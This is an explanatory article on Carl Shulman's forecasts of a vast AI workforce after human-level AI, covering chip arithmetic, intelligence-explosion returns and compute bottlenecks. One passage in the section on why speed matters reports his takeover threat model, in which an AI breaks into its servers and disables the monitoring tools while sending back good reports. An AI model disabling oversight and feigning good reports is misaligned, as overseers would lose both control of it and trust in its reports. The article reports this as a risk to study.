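# Carl Shulman's arguments about the AI workforce that would follow human-level AI

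## What Shulman argues and where he has said it

Carl Shulman is a researcher who has spent about twenty years thinking about how science, industry and military power would change once AI could do the work of skilled people. His central argument starts with the computers used to train the first human-level AI. As soon as training ended, they could run many copies of that AI, which he estimates would amount to a workforce equal to tens or hundreds of millions of people. He expects this workforce to speed up AI research first and physical industry soon after, until the world economy doubles in months instead of the roughly fifteen years it takes now.

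Shulman studied philosophy at Toronto and Harvard and law at New York University. By 2023 he was advising Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and held a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He keeps a low profile, and his fullest accounts of the argument are podcast interviews. Dwarkesh Patel released one in June 2023 in two parts, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* and *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. At 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris published *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* on June 27, 2024, and a second part on government and politics in July. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can.) An earlier 80,000 Hours interview, from 2021, covered pandemics and other non-AI threats to humanity. Because Shulman was speaking,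 many of his figures are round numbers given from memory.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has since hired Shulman as director of research at Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund that buys shares in chip, infrastructure and power companies, as Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. A blog post on the fund's March 2026 regulatory filing, *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), lists him in the same job, with a stake of between 25 and 50 percent in the firm that manages the fund. He therefore stands to gain if investors come to share his expectations, but he gave Patel the long version of his argument a year before Aschenbrenner launched the fund. No widely reported statement of his from 2025 or 2026 revises what he said in the interviews.

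### One training run, many copies

Training is the one-time computation that produces an AI model. The model begins as a huge set of numbers, which training adjusts over weeks or months as the model processes an enormous amount of text and other data. Most of this happens on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Running the finished model to do work is called inference, and each running instance is a copy.

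Training takes far more computation than running one copy because developers fit more study into a few months than a person could do in thousands of years. Suppose a model takes in, over three months, material that a single copy would need 10,000 years to read at its normal working speed. The training chips then do as much reading as 40,000 copies running at once. They also have to adjust the model after each passage, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the reading itself. When training ends, the developer still owns the chips, which could run about 120,000 copies on these made-up numbers. Memory and other practical limits change the number for real systems, but it stays large.

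A person needs about twenty years of education to earn a doctorate, and a second expert needs another twenty. A developer pays to train an AI model once and can then run many copies of it. In his conversation with Patel, Shulman compares this to Microsoft Windows, since nobody considers it an achievement to have a hundred copies of Windows. The number of chips limits how many AI workers can run at the same time, and twice as many chips can run twice as many copies.

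AI has been advancing because developers spend more on chips, each dollar buys a better chip, and better software gets more out of the same chip. Researchers combine these in a measure called effective compute, which counts a doubling of software efficiency the same as a doubling of chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that the effective compute behind AI development has grown roughly tenfold a year. Shulman gives software the leading role in what follows, because a better program can run the same week on every GPU a company already has, while a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards.

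Shulman's idea that human-level AI might be copied many times as soon as it arrives goes back to a conference paper he wrote with Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a forecast then common among AI enthusiasts: computers as powerful as the brain would become cheap within a few decades, the software would follow within two more, and human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. Sandberg explained their reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is what holds AI back, he wrote, the first human-level system will run on about the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies. After that, progress will be only as fast as hardware improvements allow. If software is the obstacle, computers will be far more powerful than necessary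 by the time someone finds the right program. This surplus, called a "hardware overhang", lets many copies, or very fast ones, start work immediately. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that AI would bring gradual change if it came early and abrupt change if it came late.

The first half of that conclusion does not hold for deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In 2010 the pair had in mind a machine just big enough to run one mind. A modern developer needs a machine big enough to train one, which takes thousands of times more computing power than running it. So even if AI arrives as soon as anyone can afford the hardware to train it, that hardware will be able to run many copies, whether or not software has lagged behind.

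### The four claims

Shulman never set out his argument as a numbered proof, but it comes down to a chain of four claims:

1. Training at ever larger scale, with better chips and software, will produce AI that can do the work of skilled people.
2. The chips that trained it can then run a very large workforce at once.
3. That workforce will improve AI itself. Each improvement makes the workforce larger or more able, so the next one comes sooner, a process known as an intelligence explosion.
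4. AI will then direct people and machines in building more machines, among them robots and chip factories, and the economy will grow at the speed at which machines can reproduce.

Any of these steps could fail to lead to the next. A huge AI workforce might sit idle waiting for slow experiments, or AI research might advance quickly while factories still took years to build.

Shulman forecasts that training will bring AI to human level, and the rest of his argument assumes this. Part of his case for it comes from biology. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolved the brains of many species, counted the cell nuclei, and found that the human brain has about the make-up expected of a scaled-up primate brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans have a longer childhood in which to learn. Shulman told Patel that, in AI terms, this is a bigger model with more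 training.

Shulman thinks other animals did not evolve the same way because a long education would rarely have benefited them. A small mammal with even odds of dying every three months has about one chance in a thousand of surviving a thirty-month childhood, so the education would nearly always be wasted. Language, tools and a long life made it worthwhile for humans. AI developers face no such obstacle, since ten times as much training costs them about ten times as much money. The comparison is good evidence that no mysterious ingredient separates people from apes, but it is weaker evidence about artificial networks, which may lack something that all primates share. Shulman himself says that brains still learn more efficiently than AI models do.

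His argument also rests on how fast developers have been adding computing power. Epoch, a research group that collects data on AI, found that the computation behind notable AI systems grew by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from the early 1950s to 2023. A little over half of those orders of magnitude came in the 58 years to 2010, and the rest came in the next 13 years, about four times as fast.

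Shulman estimates the probability that the current build-up of computing will produce human-level AI. He reasons that human-level AI must need more computing than an insect's brain and less than a blind rerun of evolution, since evolution did produce intelligence. Someone with no better information could spread their probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. In 2023 he expected the build-up to cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in roughly ten years. If human-level AI is possible at all, that would give it about a 50% chance of arriving in that decade. The even spread is an assumption, and someone who thought the last few orders of magnitude were the most likely would get a much lower probability. Shulman took the rapid gains of language models as a reason to favor a higher one.

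Spending cannot multiply like this for long, because it would soon take up the whole economy. If the build-up ends without human-level AI, Shulman expects progress to slow to the pace of ordinary economic growth, so he thinks the chance of reaching human-level AI is much higher in the near term than later in the century. In his introduction to the 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said that Shulman considers the events discussed in it more likely than not.

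### A start before human level

Shulman argues that the intelligence explosion would begin before human-level AI arrives. He told Patel that human-level AI is "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion", and that the explosion "has to start with something weaker than that."

His reason is that a system at full human level, with no major weakness, would also have the ordinary advantages of software. It would work all 168 hours of the week, have read more than any person could, and run on tens of millions of chips. Putting it to work on AI research would expand the workforce from tens of thousands of people to the equivalent of hundreds of millions. A much smaller increase would already change the pace of research.

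He proposes a threshold at which AI adds about as much to AI research as the human researchers do, raising their output by 50 or 100 percent. In 2023 he estimated that software efficiency, the amount the same chips can do, was doubling about every eight months. Doubling the researchers' output might cut that to four months, and the better AI that resulted would help more in the next round. A tool that adds only a tenth of a percent, as he guessed the fax machine did for office work, would not start this cycle.

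Weaker systems could reach the threshold through quantity. Developers can run a cheap model thousands of times to match one worker, and take the majority answer from many attempts at a problem. They can have it search through possible moves, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did when playing Go. They can also use it for work that no employer would pay people to do, such as writing a billion programming exercises to train the next model. So when Shulman speaks of a population of AI researchers, he often means an effective population, the number of people it would take to get the same result. The actual system might be a few very large models that delegate easy work to many small ones.

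Patel objected that a few exceptional people may account for most of the progress at a leading AI company, and that help with everyone else's routine work would not speed them up much. Shulman granted that partial automation can be worth very little. For example, a self-driving car with ten times the human accident rate saves a driver's wage but loses the savings to higher insurance costs. He also accepted that such bottlenecks were the reason the explosion had not begun by 2023. The stronger they are, he said, the more of the benefit comes only once AI can do the whole job. In that case, the explosion would start later than he expects and with less warning.

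### Why the speed matters to him

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Shulman began from the worry that AI systems designing their own successors would move too quickly for people to deliberate or supervise. Fifteen years later, he told 80,000 Hours that it would make an enormous difference whether AI went from a small share of scientific and economic activity to nearly all of it in twenty years or in two.

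Regulation is one reason not to wait for proof. If governments want the option of limiting AI development, they may need to know where the world's GPUs are, and a tracking system takes years to negotiate and test. By the time AI has roughly human abilities, its software might be doubling in efficiency every three months, or every month. A government that had waited until then would have only months to set up the system.

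The military balance also gives governments a motive to hurry, because each fears being on the losing side. A lead of a few months means little in slow-moving technologies, but when capabilities double every few months, it could leave one alliance with an economy and armed forces many times the size of its rival's, perhaps enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Shulman thinks most states would dislike being helpless more than they would enjoy being dominant, which leaves room for a bargain, but he expects that bargain to be much easier to reach before the race starts than during it.

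Another risk is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Shulman pointed out in the second Patel interview that the tools that monitor and correct an AI are software, so an AI able to break into the servers it runs on could switch those tools off while still sending back good reports. *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more* quotes him putting the chance of a takeover at "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. He might have said 10 percent in the 2000s, when he hoped for forty or fifty years of preparation, but he got about fifteen. Speed affects this risk because some safety problems may appear only in systems near human level, and researchers would have just the few months around that point to find and fix them.

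It also shapes his view of pauses. He told 80,000 Hours in the second 2024 interview that having two years for that late work instead of two months could matter a great deal, and that by then the evidence of danger would make governments more willing to act. He sees a stronger case for binding international controls close to the critical period than for AI companies pausing voluntarily before then. He does not support those earlier pauses because they might use up the willingness to pause before it would matter most.

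## Arithmetic from chips, brains and wages on the number of AI workers

Shulman counts AI workers in two units. A brain equivalent is enough computing power to match one human brain. A worker equivalent is the output of one human worker. A brain equivalent that never sleeps and performs as well as the best people in its field supplies many worker equivalents. Some of his figures seem to contradict one another only because they use different units.

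### Forty workers to a chip

In 2023, Shulman described to Patel an AI workforce of hundreds of millions, a figure he reached by multiplying the number of chips by the number of human workers each could match. Existing factories make tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year, and he thought each could do the work of 40 people, maybe more, if it ran software as efficient as a human mind. Ten million of them would do the work of 400 million people. The human workforce in AI and chipmaking is far smaller. Besides AI researchers, he counted more than 10,000 people designing chips at Nvidia and more than 70,000 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them.

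Shulman did not explain how he got to 40, but the figure can be reconstructed. A week has 168 hours and a person works about 40 of them, so working around the clock gives a factor of about 4. The other factor of 10 must come from matching the best people instead of typical ones. The salaries he mentioned in the same interview fit this split. A typical software engineer might earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year and the best earn millions, so a chip that did the best engineer's work without stopping could bring in close to $10 million a year, about 40 times a salary of $250,000.

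Speaking to 80,000 Hours in 2024, Shulman estimated the skill factor from the effect of education on wages. Wages double and then quadruple as people go from some high school to a university degree and then a graduate degree. An AI model gets the equivalent of a million years of study. Shulman found it plausible that this would bring 4, 8 or 16 times the wage of a typical graduate-degree holder, though he did not expect it to multiply wages by 10,000. Across that range, a chip would do the work of about 17 to 67 people.

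The allowance for hours is fairly safe, since data centers already run day and night. The allowance for skill is much less certain. Employers pay the best engineer ten times the usual salary partly because there is only one such engineer, and ten million copies would end that scarcity even if each were just as good. Patel worried instead that a million human researchers include hundreds of geniuses, while a million copies all have the same ability. Shulman replied that the right benchmark for AI with all the human abilities is peak human performance. If so, the factor of 10 is a prediction about how good the AI will be, which can't be calculated from the number of chips.

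His chip figure was also high for 2023. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, estimates that the AI chips made worldwide that year were equivalent to about 2 million Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison. At 40 workers per H100, they would have done the work of 80 million people.

Shulman was thinking of what the factories could make, though. Nvidia accounted for less than a tenth of TSMC's revenue, and he thought redirecting existing factories could increase AI chip production more than tenfold. Dean's numbers support this. AI chips took up at most 3 percent of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, and production was limited more by the fast memory that AI chips need and the process that joins it to the processor. Even with those limits, Dean forecast production equal to 11 million H100s in 2025 and 25 million in 2026,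 so Shulman's "tens of millions" would be about right three years after he said it.

### What a training run would pay for

Later in the Patel interview, Shulman said that a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars would involve enough computing to run tens or hundreds of millions of "human scale minds". These are brain equivalents, not adjusted for hours worked or skill. He did not show his calculation, and the result depends on what the money pays for.

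If one H100 counts as one brain, a developer spending $200 billion on a training run could buy the equivalent of about 7 million brains at $30,000 per chip, the price Shulman used in 2024. Renting the chips for 100 days would provide many more. According to Dean, OpenAI spent $5.4 billion on computing in 2024 for an average of 250,000 H100s, or about $2.50 per chip per hour. At that price, $200 billion would rent about 33 million chips for 100 days, and at $2 an hour it would rent 42 million.

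Shulman's range holds only if the money is assumed to rent chips rather than buy them. Even $900 billion would buy only 30 million chips, but it would rent 150 million. Renting is also a natural way to price a training run, because the chips are still there when the run ends. Dean treats the roughly $100 million cost of training GPT-4 this way, as a share of one year's spending on computing.

The supply of chips limits this count before the budget does. In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI chips would reach 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. In 2026, a $200 billion run of this kind would therefore need most of the world's AI chips, 33 million of them, and the price would surely rise as the developer tried to get them. Dean's spending figures for that year also imply a price below $1 an hour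 per chip. At that price, $200 billion would rent nearly 100 million chips for 100 days, more than twice the forecast stock.

Shulman thought the AI minds would probably be smaller than human scale, because a model could have far more education than any person and so do the same work with less computing. That would raise the number of AI workers, but he did not estimate by how much.

### One H100, one brain

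In 2024 Shulman explained why computers had not yet sped up economic growth. He said earlier machines had amounted to the brains of ants or worms, so doubling their number did little for the economy. An H100 probably comes close to a human brain in operations per second, he said, though it has less memory. But ten million new H100s a year would only raise the world's total from 8 billion brains' worth of computation to 8.01 billion.

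This is consistent with the hundreds of millions of workers he had described a year before, because the arithmetic is the same. Ten million H100s are 10 million brain equivalents, and at 40 workers each they are 400 million worker equivalents. The smaller number measures only computing power, while the larger one also assumes that the software is as good as the best people.

Nobody knows how much computing a brain does. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so Shulman's comparison matches Carlsmith's central figure. But Carlsmith's estimates from the workings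 of neurons and synapses run from 10^13 to 10^17. Across that range, the 33 million chips from the rental example equal anywhere from 330,000 brains, at 100 H100s per brain, to 3.3 billion, at 100 brains per H100.

Memory is the other weak point in the comparison. An H100 has about 90 gigabytes of fast memory, too little for a very large model. Shulman suggests spreading one human-sized model over 1,000 GPUs, which together can hold it, and running it thousands of times as often as a brain would. The copies can share one set of trained weights, and each needs separate memory only for the work it is doing. A developer with a large cluster can do this easily, but someone with a single H100 cannot run even one such model, however fast the chip is.

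Chips also sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. Dean therefore measures the work of running AI by how fast chips can read their memory, and guesses that OpenAI got only about 10 percent of the operations its chips could theoretically perform when serving customers in 2024. If that holds for human-level AI, counting each H100 as a brain overstates the number of minds by a factor of ten.

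### Other ways to count

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, estimated that the computing power needed to create the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He divided the operations used in training by the operations one copy needs in a year. For example, a training run of 10^30 operations equals 10^16 seconds of work by an AI that uses 10^14 operations a second, or about 317 million years.

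Karnofsky's figure is an amount of work, and to get that work a company would have to pay for as much computing again as it used in training. The figure also depends on the assumption that training takes vastly more computation than a year of work does.

Tom Davidson, an Open Philanthropy researcher whom Shulman advised in his work on the speed of AI progress, did a similar calculation for a model that already existed. He estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, so its chips performed about 3 × 10^18 operations a second. GPT-4 needs roughly 10^12 operations to produce one token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word, so the training chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed that each copy would produce ten tokens a second, about as fast as a person could conceivably think, read and write, which meant the chips could run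 300,000 copies at once. He expected that number to grow tenfold with each new generation, reaching 30 million by GPT-6.

The number of AI copies equals the number of AI workers only if each copy can do a worker's job. GPT-4 could not do most of what an employee does, so OpenAI did not gain 300,000 employees when it finished training the model. Davidson's method does not show when AI will be able to do a worker's job.

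The AI 2027 count comes from Dean, who forecasts that by late 2027 the leading AI company will have about 15 million H100 equivalents and use 6 percent of them to run AI researchers. That would support about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, matching the thinking of 50 million people. Dean's detailed tables give a lower estimate of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is closer to the thinking of 20 million people.

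On those figures, each H100 equivalent does as much thinking as 20 to 50 people, which is close to Shulman's 40, but mostly by coincidence. Shulman's number comes from long hours and exceptional skill, while Dean's comes from fast models on chips designed for running AI, with no allowance for hours or skill. Dean also forecasts that the best model will shrink from 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to 2 trillion during 2027 because AIs doing research will make rapid progress. The forecast therefore already assumes an intelligence explosion and is poor evidence that one would begin.

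Dean also calculates how the number of copies depends on their speed. A thousand of the specialized chips expected in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second each. The same chips could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, which is 30 times faster but cuts total output by a factor of about 15. A company might accept the lower output if its problems had to be solved one step after another. It would then have far fewer workers than in the headcount estimates, but each would be much faster.

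Shulman also assumes that all the chips run AI workers, while Dean gives 35 percent of the company's computing to research experiments, 22 percent to generating training data and 20 percent to training. Dean's reason is that a huge staff of AI researchers would be of little use without chips to test their ideas.

### How many could start work at first

Dean forecasts an average of 4 million H100 equivalents in use at the leading company during 2026. If each is equivalent to one human brain, and the only adjustment is for longer working hours, they could do the work of about 17 million people. With Shulman's full factor of 40, they could do the work of 160 million. If these forecasts are roughly right, one company already has enough chips for a workforce on the scale Shulman describes. It remains uncertain whether AI can do a skilled person's work on anything like one H100.

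The first AI to match a human worker may need far more than one chip, since Shulman expects weaker systems to match one worker only by running thousands of times. If each job needed 1,000 H100s, the 33 million chips from the rental example would fill 33,000 jobs at a time, or do the work of about 140,000 people once longer hours are included. That is more than the number of human AI researchers, but a thousandth of the workforce that Shulman's method would give at one chip per job.

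An AI using 1,000 chips would also be expensive, at $2,500 an hour if each chip costs $2.50 an hour. A skilled professional costs about $100 an hour, so the AI is cheaper only if it needs fewer than about 40 chips. Above that, companies would use it only for unusually valuable work, or for work that people could not do at any price.

A defender of the large counts can answer that such waste would not last, because reducing the computation the system needs would be one of the first jobs its owner gave it. A thousandfold reduction takes ten doublings of efficiency. That would take nearly seven years at the eight months per doubling that Shulman estimated in 2023, and less than a year at one month per doubling. The answer therefore works only if AI greatly speeds up AI research, and the headcount was supposed to be part of the evidence for that. A small first workforce could still start this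 speedup, but people would have more time to see it coming.

The counts may also be too low, because they usually assume that the developer runs its AI only on the chips that trained it. If an AI does $100 worth of work in an hour on a chip that rents for $2.50, the developer can outbid almost any other customer for computing. Dean estimates that OpenAI was using about 5 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2024, so taking over all of them would have multiplied its workforce by 20. Dean expects the largest developers to have 15 to 20 percent each by the end of 2027, so one that took over all the chips could multiply its workforce by five to seven. Running a finished model is less demanding than training one, so older and scattered chips would do.

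This expansion would take time because other companies hold long contracts for many of the chips, and rival developers with similar AI would bid for the rest. A government might also refuse to let the model run on servers outside its control. The training cluster is a sensible basis for estimating the number of AI workers in the first few months, and the world's stock of chips is a better one after that, unless governments intervene.

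Patel asked whether Shulman literally meant a million copies of one researcher thinking about the same problem. Shulman called that "a lower bound model". He reasoned that a developer who can run a million identical copies will switch to a mix of large and small models only if the mix gets more done. This is a good argument about any AI that can already do human work with about a brain's worth of computing, but it doesn't establish a minimum for an AI that needs 1,000 chips to do one person's job.

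### The limit set by energy

Shulman has also estimated how large the AI workforce could eventually become. People now use about 10^13 watts, while about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. He told 80,000 Hours that capturing 5 or 10 percent of that sunlight would provide a million watts per person. He thinks waste heat would probably limit industry's energy use, because using much more would warm the planet too much.

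A human brain runs on 20 watts. With computers that efficient, a million watts per person could power 50,000 brain equivalents for everyone on Earth, or about 400 trillion in all. Shulman values their work at $100 an hour. At that rate, an AI that never stopped working would earn $876,000 a year, and 50,000 of them would earn about $44 billion, which he rounds up to more than $50 billion per person. This figure uses today's wages, which would fall with such a large supply of labor, so it is a better measure of the quantity of work than of anyone's future income. He thinks the rest of the solar system has room for about 2 billion times as much energy use.

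The ceiling depends on computers becoming far more efficient. Dean puts the peak power use of an H100 in a data center at about 1,000 watts, 50 times as much as a brain, and expects the leading Nvidia chips of 2027 and 2028 to do only about 1.8 times as much work per watt. Even with H100s, a million watts per person would run 1,000 brain equivalents for each person, or 8 trillion in total.

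## Evidence from research records on how fast AI workers would improve AI

Shulman expects a large AI workforce to work on improving AI. How much that helps depends on how quickly the research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. To judge this, he compares how many times a technology's performance doubled with how many times the research effort behind it doubled over the same years.

### Five doublings for one in computer chips

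His main example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied research records in several industries. Shulman told Patel that the paper covered a period in which a dollar came to buy a million times as much computing, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. A million is about 20 doublings and 18 is about 4.2, so computing per dollar doubled nearly five times for each doubling of effort. Each doubling of computing per dollar needed only about 16 percent more effort than the one before.

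The economists saw this as bad news because 18 times the effort produced the same growth rate as before, which meant each researcher was achieving far less. Shulman finds the same numbers encouraging for progress. If computers did the research, each doubling of computing would double the research workforce. Keeping the next doubling on pace would require 16 percent more effort than the original workforce supplied, and the rest of the added workforce would make that doubling arrive sooner.

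His figures are close to those in the paper but measure slightly different things. Bloom and colleagues counted the transistors on a chip, not operations per dollar, and assumed that the count doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014. That makes 21 or 22 doublings, or about a three-millionfold increase. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip companies and equipment makers by the wages of college graduates. Their measure of research effort therefore includes machines and materials, which an AI workforce would not supply.

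The 18-fold rise also depends on which companies' spending is counted. Other industry-wide measures range from an 8-fold rise, which gives seven doublings of output for each doubling of effort, to a 26-fold rise, which gives four and a half. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise and a ratio of about 2.5, but Intel was tiny in 1971. All of these ratios are well above one. Shulman thought the current ratio was somewhat lower than the historical one because chipmakers are nearing physical limits.

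### The record for software

Shulman still expects software to improve first, because existing chips can run new software immediately. Even an AI workforce equal to a million chip designers would have to wait months for the first new chips.

For software, Shulman relied on *Are models getting harder to find?*, in which Tamay Besiroglu, later a co-founder of Epoch, applied the economists' method to machine learning. According to Clancy's newsletter on innovation research, *What's New Under the Sun*, Besiroglu measured effort by the number of different authors publishing in a field and progress by standard benchmarks, such as accuracy at classifying images. The number of authors grew with no visible increase in the rate of progress, so research was getting harder here too. Shulman again focused on the ratio, since the number of researchers took several years to double and software efficiency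 took less than one. But a benchmark score is a much less natural measure than a transistor count, because nobody can say how many extra workers a few points of accuracy are worth.

Shulman took his growth rates from Epoch AI. Two of them have barely changed, according to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The software rate remains much less certain. Shulman's figure came mainly from image recognition, and Erdil and Besiroglu's study, which he probably had in mind, gave a range of 4 to 25 months for the doubling time.

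For language models, the blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the doubling time, all between 6 and 8 months. One is from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the falling price of running openly available models and removed the part due to cheaper hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also cites an estimate of tenfold improvement a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and got a doubling time of about 9 months, with a range of roughly 4 to 20.

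| What doubles | Time to double, as Shulman gave it in 2023 | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | About 2 years | 1.7 years (Epoch AI) |
| Spending on large training runs | About 6 months | 6.6 months, from growth of 3.5 times a year (Epoch AI) |
| Software efficiency | Under a year, with 8 months in his examples | 3.6 months (Cunningham and colleagues, highest rate cited) to 9 months (Tadepalli, pooled) |

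Many estimates of software progress measure the computation needed to train a model to a given standard, but Tadepalli points out that the size of the AI workforce depends on the computation needed to run it. A technique that halves the computation needed for training does not by itself let the same chips run twice as many workers, so Shulman's assumption that it does is a simplification.

### A series of shorter doublings

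Shulman told Patel that each doubling of software efficiency might take 25 to 35 percent more effort than the last. The calculations below are illustrations, not forecasts, of what this would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress.

If each doubling takes 30 percent more effort than the last but twice as many workers are available to do it, it takes 0.65 times as long. A doubling that took 8 months is followed by one of 5.2 months, then 3.4, then 2.2. An endless series of these doublings would take 8 / (1 − 0.65), or about 23 months. The total is 21 months if the increase in effort is 25 percent, and 25 months if it is 35 percent. Software can't improve forever, so the pattern must end at some point, but the early doublings take nearly all of the time. Ten doublings, the thousandfold gain that would make a very expensive first AI worker affordable, would take just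 under 23 months, compared with nearly seven years at a constant pace.

Shulman also gave Patel a looser version, in which the doubling time falls from eight months to four, then two, then one. If those are consecutive doublings, infinitely many of them would take 16 months in total, and either the research never gets harder or the AIs improve in quality as well as number. He may instead have been naming points along the way. At 30 percent, the doubling time drops below four months on the third doubling and below one month on the sixth.

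The 30 percent figure is equivalent to about 2.6 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, which is more favorable than most later estimates. Tadepalli collects central values of 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models, and his own estimate is 1.07. At a value of exactly one, every doubling would take as long as the last, and at 0.83 progress would slow down. In the same illustration, ten doublings would take about 28 months at 1.89, 50 months at 1.2 and 66 months at 1.07. The published ranges include both Shulman's explosion and a speedup that outsiders might hardly notice.

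These calculations leave out the long period in which AI does some of the research and people do the rest. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which grew out of earlier work by Shulman, covers that period. Davidson assumed that AI's strength at some tasks only partly makes up for its absence from others, so the work people still have to do slows the rest. Users can enter their own values for the pace of software progress, the returns to further research and the gains from larger models, and easily see which assumptions produce a fast takeoff. Those values still have to come from evidence like the records above.

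### When more researchers need more chips

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't provide more of them. Doubling the AI workforce without adding chips for experiments might therefore multiply useful research effort by less than two. At Shulman's 30 percent, each doubling takes less time than the last only if that multiple is above 1.3, and more time if it is below 1.3.

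A common way to estimate the multiple is to assume that companies spend money where it does the most good, so that an input's share of the budget reflects its importance. If labor's share is *a*, doubling the workers multiplies research effort by 2^*a*, and *a* has to be above 0.38 for the multiple to pass 1.3. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, labor's share of research spending in American statistics. That gives a multiple of 1.62. In an illustrative series, the doublings then take 8 months, 6.4 months, 5.1 months and so on, for a total of about 40 months. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing leading AI models. That gives a multiple of 1.26, so each doubling takes slightly longer than the last, starting with 8 months and then about 8.3.

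Patel asked how an AI could get quick feedback on an idea that needed a $10 million training run to test. Shulman agreed that experiments on very large models would be expensive, but he expected AI to learn what it could from small networks and from short math and programming problems, then apply it to full-size models. He had also conceded that some apparent software progress comes from having more chips, because they allow more experiments and because some methods only help in bigger models.

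Later research has made that concession look important. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that training methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year when used at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the difference reflects how AI works, small experiments will miss many of the best ideas, and ideas found without more chips may be worth less. The difference might instead reflect what researchers were looking for, since they had good reason to develop methods for large models while companies kept buying more chips.

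In 2025 the research organization Forethought published two papers on whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. In one, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that each doubling of effort yields between 1 and 4 doublings of efficiency. In the other, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Both papers assume AI that can do all the research, so an explosion is plausible on these estimates if extra workers can make up for a fixed supply of chips.

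Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested that condition with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far the companies shifted from people to chips as computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, which shows how well one can replace the other. They expressed this as an elasticity of substitution. Above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and at 0, adding one input is useless without more of the other.

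Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, a result that would allow an explosion. When they instead counted experiments close to the size of the latest models, which have become more expensive as the models have grown, they got −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. If the second estimate is right, a shortage of chips would soon limit an AI workforce of any size. An explosion would then be possible only if software progress could speed itself up even with a fixed human staff, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

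Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Epoch later estimated that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. The two sets of figures may rest on different definitions of research, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Their paper is most useful for showing how much the results depend on whether a small experiment can replace a large one.

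A limit set by today's chips would also loosen as companies bought more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Such growth can keep AI improving quickly even if the software loop can't sustain itself, but progress then depends on money and factories.

### Exceptional researchers and unfinished automation

Shulman partly answered Patel's objection that a few exceptional people, such as Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, make most of the breakthroughs. He accepted that some researchers contribute more than ten times the average, but thought much of the field's progress came from experiments and engineering, such as building large clusters of chips and fitting programs to them. Researchers at leading companies had told him that AI helped little with the work they knew best and more with side tasks, which left them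 more time for the hard parts. Work that AI can do in huge quantities, such as writing training exercises, might also account for more of the progress in future.

People can easily overestimate how much time AI frees for researchers. If AI does a fifth of a researcher's work without taking any of the researcher's time, the researcher can get 25 percent more done. AI would have to do a third of the work to raise output by 50 percent, and half to double it.

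Partial automation can save even less if someone has to check all of the AI's work. Patel thought this made the argument circular, since AI progress is needed to make AI reliable, but unreliable AI can't speed up that progress. Shulman answered that AI doesn't have to start the process. People were already adding computing power at an extraordinary rate, and he expected this to make AI reliable enough to contribute. His answer holds if the human-led buildup achieves that before the money runs out.

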